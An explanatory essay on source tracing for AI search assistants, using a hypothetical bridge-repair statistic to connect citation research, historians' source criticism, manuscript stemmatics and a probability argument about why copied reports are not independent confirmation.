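# Teaching AI assistants to trace claims to their original source

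## Origins, copies and how an AI assistant finds its sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web and answer a question with links to the pages they found. The same claim often appears on many of those pages because publishers copy and rewrite one another, so the linked page may be several steps away from where the claim began. Source tracing means following a claim back through its copies to the document where someone first established it.

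In a hypothetical example, a national transport agency inspects the country's road bridges and reports that twelve percent need repair within ten years. A wire service, which sells its stories to other news outlets, reports the twelve percent figure but leaves out the ten-year period. Forty websites rewrite the wire story, and some change "need repair" to "unsafe".

### The terms

The agency's report is the *origin* of the twelve percent figure. A claim's origin is the document or recording in which the person or body that established the claim first made it. Nobody established that twelve percent of the bridges are unsafe, so that claim has no origin, even though one of the forty sites was the first to publish it.

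A *primary source* is material from people who took part in a matter, observed it or measured it. The report is one, and so are the inspectors' field notes, even if the percentage appears nowhere in them. A *secondary source* interprets, checks or combines primary sources. An engineer's article comparing this report with the previous three would be one. If she concluded from the comparison that the backlog of repairs had doubled, her article would be a secondary source on the bridges and also the origin of the claim about the backlog.

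*Original reporting* is journalism that establishes facts through the reporter's own interviews, documents or observation. A local reporter who obtained the inspection files and found that the agency had skipped the bridges on its busiest road would be doing original reporting, unlike the forty rewriters. In 2019 Google told the people who rate its search results to give such work their highest mark. In *Elevating original reporting in Search*, Google describes this work as providing information that "would not otherwise have been known had the article not revealed it". Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that Google offered no "absolute definition", and borderline cases are easy to find. For example, a wire reporter who phones the agency and gets one new fact has done some original reporting, even if the rest of the story is a summary.

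The forty rewrites are *derivative copies*, pages that repeat a claim from another page, verbatim or reworded, without checking it. Any two of them are also linked by *source dependence*, which means that one source took a claim from the other or both took it from a third. *Data Fusion* (2015), a work on merging databases that disagree, defines copying in almost the same way: two sources derive the same part of their data, directly or transitively, from a common source. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for deciding between conflicting sources, names both patterns in the bridge story. The forty sites are co-copying because they all drew on the wire service, even if their editors never saw one another's pages, and each site copies the agency transitively.

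*Corroboration* is support from a source that reached the same claim independently. A university team that inspected its own sample of bridges and found about twelve percent would corroborate the agency. The forty sites would not, and if they all relied on one weak origin, a writer who cited the number of sites as proof would be committing citation laundering.

Whether a source is primary depends on the question. A newspaper article about the report is a secondary source on the state of the bridges. For a historian who wants to know what the press told the public that week, the same article is a primary source, and so are the rewrites with "unsafe" in the headline. An assistant therefore can't rely on a list of primary websites drawn up in advance and has to judge each page against what the user asked.

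### From question to citation

When a user asks how many of the country's bridges are unsafe, the assistant's language model first determines whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. A direct answer comes from the model's training, so there is no page to cite.

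If the model does search, it writes its own queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send narrower queries. For each query, the search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system places text from those pages in the model's input. This whole process is called *retrieval*. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can also write and run code that filters the results before they reach its input, so some listed pages may never reach the model. The model then writes an answer and attaches citations to parts of it.

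For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet service to one of the models behind ChatGPT, repeated this 13 times up to early October 2026, and logged what its searches returned. For each question, the model wrote about four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. Its searches had returned all 22,315 of the page addresses it cited, so in this system an original source has no chance of being cited if the searches miss it. The model was small and the questions were commercial, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a larger model answering non-commercial questions.

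### Where the origin drops out

The first place is the index. Google says its search engine works in three stages: programs called crawlers download pages, Google analyses them and stores what it learns in an index, and the search engine returns matches from that index when someone enters a query. Google doesn't guarantee any of these stages for any page. Its crawlers may be unable to reach pages that require a login. Google also groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative page in each group as the one it may show in results. This grouping removes some clutter from the forty rewrites, but the most representative page may not be the earliest, so a copy may appear in place of the wire story.

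Publishers also keep crawlers out on purpose. A site can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. OpenAI states that sites that opt out of its search crawler do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though they may still appear as navigational links. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 20.0% of 504 publishers block this crawler. Only 1.2% block the crawler for Microsoft's Bing, so publishers are refusing AI products rather than search in general. Blocking is far more common among the largest outlets. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported that 71% of almost 100 top British and American news sites were blocking AI crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. The Associated Press, a wire service, blocked every AI crawler in that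 analysis, but all of them can still fetch a rewrite of an AP story from a site that doesn't block them.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found the same imbalance between the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and those of misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets for accuracy. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Of the misinformation sites, 9.1% did. The study counted a site if it blocked any one of 63 crawlers, including those that only collect training data, so the 60% overstates the share of reputable sites that a live search loses, but this is less likely to explain the gap between the two groups.

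Blocking may keep AI assistants from fewer original sources than these counts suggest. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and OpenAI says the file's rules may not apply when a user's own request sends ChatGPT to a page. The counts also cover only news sites. A transport agency presumably wants people to read its report, so blocking is more likely to limit access to original reporting than to official documents. Paywalls also mainly limit access to reporting, since newspapers have them and transport agencies mostly don't.

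Even when a search returns the original source, the model may not cite it if it ranks too low. In the logs that Chen and Koudas collected, the model cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks six to ten, and 3.5% of those at ranks eleven to twenty. Position alone explains part of this difference. Chen and Koudas also removed the search and showed the model eight real sources in shuffled order. The model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. A Gemini model given the same test showed no such effect.

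The ranking tended to favour pages close in meaning to the queries, though the tendency was weak and most of the order remained unexplained. For the bridge question, even a weak tendency would favour the wrong pages. The user asked about "unsafe" bridges, so the queries will probably contain that word or a similar one. They would then match the pages whose writers introduced the error better than the agency's report, which was about repair. This is a prediction from how the ranking seems to work, and nobody has measured this particular case. Results also vary between attempts. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the model's queries overlapped by 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%, so the agency's report could appear in one user's answer but not in another's.

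Finally, the model may have the origin in its input but not cite it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, call the difference between the relevant pages a system visits and the pages it cites the "attribution gap". In about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant sites and left a median of five uncited, while Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Those products are no longer current. The Gemini model that Chen and Koudas followed in summer 2026 cited about ten pages per answer and cited none in 15.6% of answers.

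Neither team recorded which uncited pages were origins, so an attribution gap doesn't directly measure how many origins went uncited. One result suggests that ChatGPT's model may even favor origins. An internet provider's site is usually the origin for its own prices, and among pages at equal rank, the odds of a citation from the model were 1.71 times as high for pages on the providers' own sites and only 0.30 times as high for Reddit threads.

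### Support, origin and reliability

"Checking sources" can mean any of three tasks, and an assistant can do one well while failing at the others.

One is checking whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human annotators judge whether a given source supports a model's statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 models and found that their links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three citation measures for every provider and got worse as the models searched more. An assistant could pass a support test and still mislead the user about the bridges if it said that twelve percent are unsafe and linked to a rewrite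 with exactly those words.

Finding where the claim began is a separate task. The assistant has to go from the rewrite to the wire story and then to the agency, and notice that the ten years disappeared at the first step and "unsafe" came in at the second. Much of the work on citation quality leaves this out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through AI systems, separates five conditions that current systems often run together: whether a citation is present, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts it, and whether the answer omits evidence. An answer can pass checks on all five even if no one has checked where the cited page got its information. Few web pages carry a full record of their *provenance*, meaning where their information came from, but some photographs and videos do, in signed records called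 Content Credentials.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tested a narrow version of the task by giving models a chain of sources and asking them to label the type of each. Four models made no mistakes, while some others labelled relayed reports as first-hand testimony. In the bridge example, that would be like mistaking the wire reporter for one of the inspectors.

An original source can be wrong, as the first person to spread a false rumour is. The agency may have inspected too few bridges, or it may have an interest in a larger repair budget. Once an assistant has found the agency's report, it can look for how many bridges the inspectors visited and what they counted as needing repair, and it may find that the inspections were poor. In that case, an auditor who rechecked them would be a better guide than the agency, even though the auditor's work is a secondary source.

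### Training, and the two questions

One of the two main ways developers can change how a finished model behaves is *fine-tuning*, in which they continue its training on examples of the behaviour they want so that its outputs come to resemble them. Here, an example could pair a page of search results about the bridges with an answer that cites the agency's report and keeps the ten years. OpenAI used fine-tuning to build the model behind ChatGPT search, which launched in 2024. MarTech's *ChatGPT search officially launches* quotes the company describing the model as a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned partly on outputs from another of its models.

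In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades each one, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The developers don't have to write out the right sequence of searches, but they need a scoring rule that distinguishes the agency's report from a good rewrite of it. If the rule checks only whether the cited source supports the claim, an answer that cites the rewrite containing "unsafe" gets full marks.

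OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* promises to connect people with "original, high-quality content from the web". OpenAI is more guarded on its help page, where it tells users to open a cited source, check that it supports the answer, and turn to an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

Two questions remain. The first is whether an assistant should prefer the origin of a claim to its copies. A clear and accurate summary may serve a reader better than three hundred pages of inspection tables, and some origins are less trustworthy than the people who later checked them, so the preference is less obvious than the bridge example makes it look. The second is whether developers can train an assistant to find the origin and cite it. They might succeed and produce an assistant that faithfully cites bad reports. Or the preference may be right, but the pages an assistant can reach may contain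 too little information to act on it.

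## Why historians and editors go back to the origin, and when they do not

By about 1900, historians had written down their rules for deciding how far to trust copies. They call the practice *source criticism*, which means working out what a document is and where its contents came from before relying on it. Bernheim (1903), in *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, divided the work into external criticism, to determine whether a source is admissible as evidence, and internal criticism, to determine whether the events it describes really happened. Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, turned the same division into lists of questions for students. Students still get such lists. In *Handreichung zur Quellenkritik und Quelleninterpretation*, a handout for the University of Mannheim, Löhr asks for a document's place, date, author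 and addressee, and then whether the author was relying on third parties.

### Questions to put to a document

The external questions are who made the document, where, when and from what sources. The last is the easiest to forget. A book written in Paris in 1890 may repeat one from 1850 without mentioning it, in which case the 1850 author is responsible for the claim. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler who borrowed passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius. Those passages are not evidence about the ninth century, however well historians can date Einhard's book. German and English editors had begun to print borrowed passages in small type, which let readers see that some celebrated chronicles contained almost nothing original.

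The internal questions are what the author meant, whether he believed it and whether he had good grounds to. Langlois and Seignobos put practical advantage first among the motives for lying and thought it affected most official documents. Their warning also applies to assistants that cite official bodies instead of reporters. They distrusted answers given to an authority to fill up a form, because someone with little interest in the question will guess. They also distrusted large totals, since the author may have added up smaller ones that were wrong. The transport agency's report on the bridges is open to all three suspicions, because its national percentage is built from thousands of inspection forms.

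So source criticism does not trust a source more because it is the origin of a claim. Historians look for the origin because it is the only place where they can examine how someone established the claim. The two authors point out that calling a document authentic establishes where it came from, not whether it is true. They also object to sorting authors into good and bad and then believing everything the good ones wrote. A critic has to judge each statement separately, because the same report can contain both careful statements and guesses.

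Most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general who describes his own battle is mostly repeating what his officers told him. In such cases, they wrote, "the chase must be pursued from one intermediary to another" until the historian reaches the person who first made the statement and can ask whether that person observed accurately. They admitted that the chase nearly always fails for lack of documents. It should succeed more often with recent web pages, where the rewritten article, the wire story and the original report may all still be online.

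### When agreement counts

Langlois and Seignobos allowed historians to count agreeing documents only after they had worked out which statements came from separate observations. If three chroniclers record an event and two of them copied the third, the event has one witness. How much a second, independent observation adds is a question for probability theory.

To detect copying, they relied on the fact that people see complicated events differently, so two accounts with the same details in the same order must go back to one observation. They concluded that agreement on a few points between accounts that otherwise differ proves more than agreement on everything, which they called a paradox.

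This works better for battles than for statistics. Two teams that competently inspected the same bridges would both get about twelve percent, so the match wouldn't show whether one had copied the other. The details reported with the number are more informative. If forty sites all leave out the ten-year period, they very probably took the figure from the wire story or from one another.

Where there were no such signs, the two authors required proof that two statements were independent before treating their agreement as confirmation. Having different writers isn't enough, because observers can share an interest or a prejudice, or let one of them write for the whole group. A university team that took the agency's money and worked from the agency's inspection files would not be a second observer, even if it wrote its own report.

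When a fact had only one witness, they recommended attributing it to that witness, as in "Thucydides states." They complained that historians rarely did this, so wars known only from Herodotus seemed more certain than the French Revolution, of which hundreds of contemporaries had left conflicting accounts. An assistant can follow the advice by adding a few words, writing that the agency reports twelve percent instead of stating the figure as a fact.

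### A family tree for four manuscripts

Editors of ancient and medieval texts have the most exact method for sorting copies. The author's own manuscript has usually disappeared, leaving copies of copies that differ from one another. Editors work out which manuscript descends from which and draw the result as a family tree, called a *stemma*, before they choose between the differing words. The method is often named after Karl Lachmann, a German classicist, but many scholars developed it between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries, as Paolo Chiesa explains in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020).

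Editors work out how manuscripts are related from shared mistakes. Copyists working separately are very unlikely to make the same odd mistake in the same place, so manuscripts that share one probably descend from a single copy that contained it. Shared correct words don't help, because any careful copyist would preserve them.

Suppose a chronicle survives in four manuscripts that differ in one sentence about a raid. In all four, the next sentence is "The following day all these men went home on the ferry."

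| Manuscript | The sentence about the raid |
|---|---|
| A | In May the duke crossed the river and burned the mill. |
| B | In March the duke crossed the river with three hundred men and burned the ferry. |
| C | In May the bishop crossed the river with three hundred men and burned the ferry. |
| D | In May the bishop crossed the river with thirty men and burned the ferry. |

The men can't have gone home on a ferry they had burned, so "ferry" is a mistake, and B, C and D share it. Two copyists are unlikely to have turned a mill into a ferry independently, so the editor infers that B, C and D descend from a lost manuscript, X, in which the mistake first appeared.

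A has a mistake of its own. Its copyist left out the number of men, so "these men" in the next sentence refers to nobody. Someone copying from A could not have guessed that there were three hundred, so X does not descend from A, and the two come from the original by separate lines.

C and D both have "bishop", while A and B have "duke". Since A and B belong to separate lines of descent, the original and X must both have had "duke", and "bishop" came in later. D repeats every mistake in C and adds another, "thirty", where B and C agree on three hundred. The simplest explanation is that D's copyist worked from C, although an editor would want evidence from more than one sentence before concluding this. If so, the editor can set D aside, because everything in it was either copied from C or introduced afterward.

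A majority vote would have chosen "ferry" over "mill" by three to one. But B, C and D count as a single witness, X, so the vote is tied at one each, and the editor chooses "mill" because of the journey home. A and C have "May", A and B have "duke", and B and C have "three hundred". The restored sentence reads "In May the duke crossed the river with three hundred men and burned the mill", and none of the four manuscripts contains it.

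Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. In two of them the words "ac talibus" have run together into the senseless "actibus", so editors place those two in one family. The same pair also has "nimium", a common word, in place of the rare "mimum". Editors give this second error little weight because two copyists could have made it independently. To point to a shared source, a mistake must also be hard to correct, because a later copyist could otherwise have fixed it and removed the evidence.

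The method has weaknesses that also matter for web pages. It assumes that each copyist used one manuscript. A copyist who compared two could take the correct words from both, and the result might look like the best manuscript but be the least useful for working out the family tree. Journalists do the same when they correct a wire story against the press release. This helps their readers, but it removes the shared mistakes that would have shown where the story came from. Editors also assume a single original, though authors revise their work. If the agency reissued its report with a corrected figure, both versions would be genuine.

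Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, raised a more general objection in 1928. Of 110 family trees of French manuscripts that he examined, 105 split into exactly two branches at the top. When two branches disagree, neither has a majority, so the editor has to use their own judgement, as with the mill. Bédier concluded that the method itself was flawed. Later scholars replied that the trees include only surviving manuscripts, and that manuscripts on other branches may have been lost.

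Age is a poor way to break such a tie, because a young manuscript may be a direct copy of a very good old one that has since disappeared. More than 80 manuscripts survive of the *Dialogus* by the medieval writer Petrus Alfonsi, and two of the most useful for restoring the text are several centuries younger than the oldest. The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali made this principle a maxim in his 1934 book on textual transmission, *recentiores non deteriores*, or "later manuscripts are not necessarily worse". He may have coined the phrase or taken it up from others, according to the entry *Pasquali, Giorgio* in an online lexicon of the field, and the lexicon's entry *Recentiores non deteriores* traces the rule behind it to the eighteenth century.

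Similarly, a web page posted this morning that reproduces the agency's table in full is better evidence of what the agency found than the first day's wire story. Even D would regain its value if C later lost the page describing the raid, just as an archived copy gains value when a publisher deletes the original.

### How experts read web pages

Wineburg (1991), in *Historical Problem Solving*, studied whether historians follow these rules. He had eight historians and eight high-school students think aloud while reading documents about the battle of Lexington, which opened the American War of Independence. The historians looked at who had written a document before they read it 98% of the time, while the students did so 31% of the time.

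The habit carried over badly to the web. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose, and 60% of the students chose the College. Wineburg and McGrew also scored participants' conclusions about the College from 0 to 2. Fact checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16.

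In another task, participants looked at minimumwage.com, which appears to belong to a neutral research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both the site and the institute. All ten fact checkers discovered the firm, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students.

The historians mostly stayed on the page and examined it closely. Seven of the ten remarked on the College article's references, and several took them as a reason to trust it. The fact checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to see what others had written about the publisher, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name and opening its Wikipedia entry. On SourceWatch, a site about lobbying groups, another found a quotation from a reporter who had visited the institute and seen no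 sign of an office. She opened the radio story that SourceWatch cited and searched it to confirm the claims. In little more than two minutes, she had used a secondary source to orient herself and traced the claim that mattered.

The study is good evidence for checking who is behind a page, but weaker evidence for tracing claims to their origin. Its tasks centred on websites that hid or played down their owners' agendas, which favours people who investigate owners for a living. Participants could succeed without finding where a claim began. With ten people in each professional group, individual differences also affect the results a lot, and two of the historians read much as the fact checkers did.

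Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, based a classroom method partly on this research. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019), he tells students to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. According to a history of the method, *SIFT: The Four Moves*, he intended it to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which he thought came from librarians' criteria for building collections and worked poorly on the open web. In *Lateral reading* (2021), Breakstone and colleagues cite earlier classroom studies in which students learned the fact checkers' habits, and report that college students could also learn them in an online course.

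The third and fourth moves can send readers to different sources. *SIFT*, a version of the lesson in a University of Baltimore textbook, uses the example of a hypothetical article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announcing that koalas are extinct. It advises readers not to spend time on the foundation and to look for the best source on the subject, or to scan several and see what experts agree on. Tracing has a narrower purpose. Another textbook version, *The SIFT Method*, gives the example of a claim about a new medical treatment that is supposedly based on a research paper. The reader goes back to the paper to check whether the claim presents it accurately, but doesn't have to believe the paper or prefer it to a good review of the treatment.

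### Rules that favour checked summaries

Wikipedia goes further and makes secondary sources the normal basis of an article. Its policy against original research allows editors to cite a primary source for facts that any educated reader could verify there, but not to interpret the source themselves. An editor could cite the agency's report for the twelve percent figure. To write that budget cuts are causing the bridges to decay, the editor would need a published source that states this conclusion, even if the report's tables seemed to show it.

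The policy suits Wikipedia because its editors are volunteers, many of them anonymous, and readers can't judge whether a given editor is able to read an engineering survey. Leaving interpretation to published authors also gives editors a way to settle arguments. Neither reason implies that secondary sources are more accurate in general. But an AI assistant is in a similar position to these editors when it draws its own conclusion from three hundred pages of tables that the user will never open.

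Medicine has a stronger reason to look beyond single primary sources, because one study can easily be wrong by chance. In a *systematic review*, researchers fix their question and methods in advance, search for every study that meets set criteria, assess each for bias, and pool the results if the studies are similar enough. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 levels of evidence place systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top for questions about treatment.

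A well-known case is corticosteroids, drugs that help the lungs of babies about to be born too early. The first trial, published in 1972, had encouraging results, but most later trials were too small to be convincing on their own, and many obstetricians did not adopt the treatment. Around 1990, reviewers combined the trials and established that the drugs cut the odds of a baby dying by 30 to 50%. An assistant that faithfully cited only one of the smaller trials could have left its user thinking the question was open.

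Primary sources can also be misleading. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet*, based on a study of twelve children, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Much of the later alarm goes back to that paper, so an assistant that always preferred the origin would send worried parents to it. Many sound papers are also of little use to someone who can't tell a strong trial from a weak one. Wikipedia advises editors of medical articles to rely on reviews and generally avoid citing individual studies.

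### Where the rules conflict

All of these practices treat unchecked copies the same way. The editor of the chronicle discards D. When several newspapers in one region print the same wire story, Wikipedia's guideline on which subjects deserve an article does not count them as several sources. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, tells its reviewers to group all the reports of one trial and count the trial once.

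Reviewers who miss duplicate publications can get the wrong answer. In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) looked at trials of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. They found that 28% of the patient data had been published more than once, often without acknowledgement. Trials with better results were more likely to be duplicated, and including the duplicates made the drug look 23% more effective than it was.

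Much of the remaining disagreement goes away once the question is specific. If a user asks what the agency found, its report is the best source, and a summary can at best match it. If the user asks whether the country's bridges are getting worse, one report isn't enough, and the engineer's comparison of it with the previous three is a better source. Langlois and Seignobos were discussing chroniclers who passed on what they had heard when they wrote that a second-hand statement has no value beyond what it reproduces from its source. Their remark doesn't apply to the engineer, whose comparison is in none of the reports, so it isn't a flat rejection of Wikipedia's rule.

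Historians and Wikipedia's editors do conflict over reputation. The editors judge a source largely by whether its publisher is known for checking facts, and they keep a list that grades outlets on this. Langlois and Seignobos warned against this kind of sorting into good and bad authors. A respected newspaper that reprints the wire service's twelve percent figure without checking it could be accepted on Wikipedia, but by the historians' standard it is one more copy. Reputation is a tempting and usually reasonable shortcut for an assistant that has to choose among thousands of pages in seconds. But it only indicates how often an outlet checks its claims, and the user needs to know whether anyone checked this one. Better evidence would be something on the page that a copyist could not have supplied, such as a second count or an interview with an inspector.

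Even a systematic review can rest on sources that nobody has checked. In 2021 several reviews found that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths from covid-19. One of the most influential trials behind this result was an Egyptian study posted online before peer review. The site hosting it withdrew it that July, after Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found copied text in the paper and serious problems in the patient records. When the team behind one of the reviews left out the suspect data, the survival benefit disappeared. They had followed normal practice by relying on the trials' published summaries. Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The lesson of ivermectin*, argued that reviewers should ask for individual patients' records before pooling any trial's results.

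## How much repeated reports are worth: the probability argument

Langlois and Seignobos held that historians should count agreeing documents only when they come from separate observations. Probability theory explains why, and it shows roughly how large the error is when someone counts copies as independent witnesses.

Suppose a user wants to know whether more than one in ten of the country's bridges need repair, and has no idea either way. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so this user starts at even odds, or 1 to 1. The user then finds a page containing the claim. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the page would contain the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the page would contain it if the claim were false.

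If a source would assert the claim with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 4. Reading it raises even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A source that would have asserted the claim in either case has a ratio of 1, so reading it leaves the odds unchanged.

### Five pages, or one page five times

If five such sources checked the bridges independently and all assert the claim, the user multiplies the odds by 4 five times and gets 1,024 to 1. If one source checked and the other four copied it, the odds are 4 to 1. The four would have repeated the first source whether it was right or wrong, so each copy has a ratio of 1 for anyone who has read the first source. A user who mistakes the copies for separate checks will put the chance of error at about one in a thousand when it is one in five.

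In this argument, two sources are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't help us predict the other's. Good sources can be independent and still agree often, because they are often right.

Most real pages fall between a pure copy and a fresh inspection. Suppose each later page copies the first with probability c and otherwise reports a fresh inspection. It then repeats the claim with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.8 if the claim is true and c + (1 − c) × 0.2 if it is false. Its ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

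| Chance that each later page copied (c) | Each later page multiplies the odds by | Odds after five agreeing pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 294 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes more than two thirds of the odds. At c = 0.5, it takes fourteen later pages to raise the odds as much as four independent ones. But the ratio of 1.5 is an average for a reader who can't tell which pages checked the claim. For a page that has its own interview with an inspector, the ratio may go back up to 4, so one sign of checking can be worth more than several extra pages.

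The table also assumes that if someone had checked the claim and disagreed, the user would have seen their page. Often the user wouldn't, because a reporter who looks into a claim and finds no evidence for it may not write about it, and a search for "unsafe bridges" favours pages that call the bridges unsafe. If a search would have returned ten agreeing pages whether or not the claim was true, their agreement has a ratio of 1.

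Readers who disagree about c can draw opposite conclusions from the same pages. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) treats this as one way people move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose five pages assert the claim about the bridges and three deny it, and a denial divides the odds by 4. One reader believes the five checked separately and two of the three copied the other, and ends at 256 to 1 in favour. Another believes the three checked separately and the five share one origin, and ends at 16 to 1 against. Both started at even odds and did the arithmetic correctly. They could settle the argument by finding out where the pages got their information, though in experiments people often discount copies too little even when they know about the copying.

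Copying can also change the claim. If each retelling alters it with probability 0.05, the chance that it survives five retellings intact is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. If an altered version is no better than a coin toss, the ratio for a page at the end of that chain falls from 4 to about 2.7. The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, and real alterations tend to go in one direction. "In need of repair" is more likely to become "unsafe" than the reverse, because "unsafe" makes a better headline. Comparing copies won't necessarily expose a change, because if the wire service drops the ten-year period, all forty websites will omit it too.

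### Does a follower's agreement count for anything?

Philosophers have argued about the claim that copies add nothing, mostly by asking whether it should matter to a layperson that most experts take one side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, answered with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than his opinion alone does.

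Goldman's proof generalizes the calculation above. The likelihood ratio for the guru and a follower together equals the guru's ratio multiplied by the follower's ratio given what the guru believes. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add weight, a second believer has to be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That can happen because she made her own observation or experiment, or because she went through the first person's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed.

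Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in their Portuguese survey *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's objection that Goldman holds the probabilities fixed even though learning who follows an expert could change them. Suppose several sensible people accept a local meteorologist's forecast because they know her record. They may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters, and their trust is a reason to believe her.

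Jennifer Lackey (2013) similarly argued that it matters how a follower came to agree. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked her working first, his agreement is worth something. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, it is still worth a little. If he copied without thinking, Lackey says he was irrational and doesn't count as an equal of the others, so we can ignore him without any principle about dependence.

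Barnett accepts much of this but still defends the principle. His test is whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we don't know what Chad thinks of Beth, seeing him copy her answer gives us new evidence, because it shows that he rates her highly. If we already know his opinion of her, his copying adds nothing, and we would have the same reason to trust Beth's answer if he had missed the exam.

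This seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than the papers suggest. Goldman's condition already gives weight to a follower who would have refused to follow a bad source. Coady and Lackey add a reminder that few followers are as blind as the guru's, and that we often don't know in advance whom those followers would trust.

The same point supports a defence of much-copied sources, the selection argument. Many journalists may quote one engineer because she is the best, so her popularity is evidence in her favour. But the strength of this evidence is limited. Suppose two engineers disagree about the bridges, and the better one is right in 80% of their disagreements. Ten reporters independently choose whom to quote, each with a 60% chance of picking the better engineer. If nine pick the same engineer, the odds that she is the better of the two are about 26 to 1, but the odds that she is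 right about the bridges are only about 3.5 to 1. A thousand more reporters could never raise the odds that she is right above 4 to 1, because even the better engineer is wrong in one disagreement out of five. One independent inspection with a ratio of 4 would raise them from 3.5 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

Reporters may also quote her because she answers her phone, or because other reporters quoted her last week. Economists call the second pattern an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow those who went before them, and from then on their choices give no information about what they know themselves. Coady uses this literature to identify what he thinks Goldman got right.

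Coady makes a bolder argument about rumours, which are closer to the case of the forty websites. People prefer to pass on what they find plausible, so each retelling filters out some implausible rumours, and one that has travelled far should normally be more credible. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds him persuasive on experts but not on rumours. A false story can seem plausible to people who share other false beliefs, as the blood libel did among antisemites in medieval Europe. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread, but there the listeners have something at stake, some of them know the facts, and they remember who was wrong last time. A website that rewrites wire stories for advertising revenue meets none of these conditions, though an editor there would presumably still catch an impossible figure, such as 120% of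 bridges needing repair.

### Dependence without copying

Sources can fail to be independent even if nobody copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by watching how they walk, a method that they may all have discovered separately, that is right 90% of the time, and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that it is male is still 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so, because their agreement was predictable. Two teams of inspectors who both judge bridges by looking at the paint would have the same problem. So would outlets that agree in advance to publish the same falsehood. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, calls this collusion. Such outlets look independent, and tracing copied text would not reveal the collusion.

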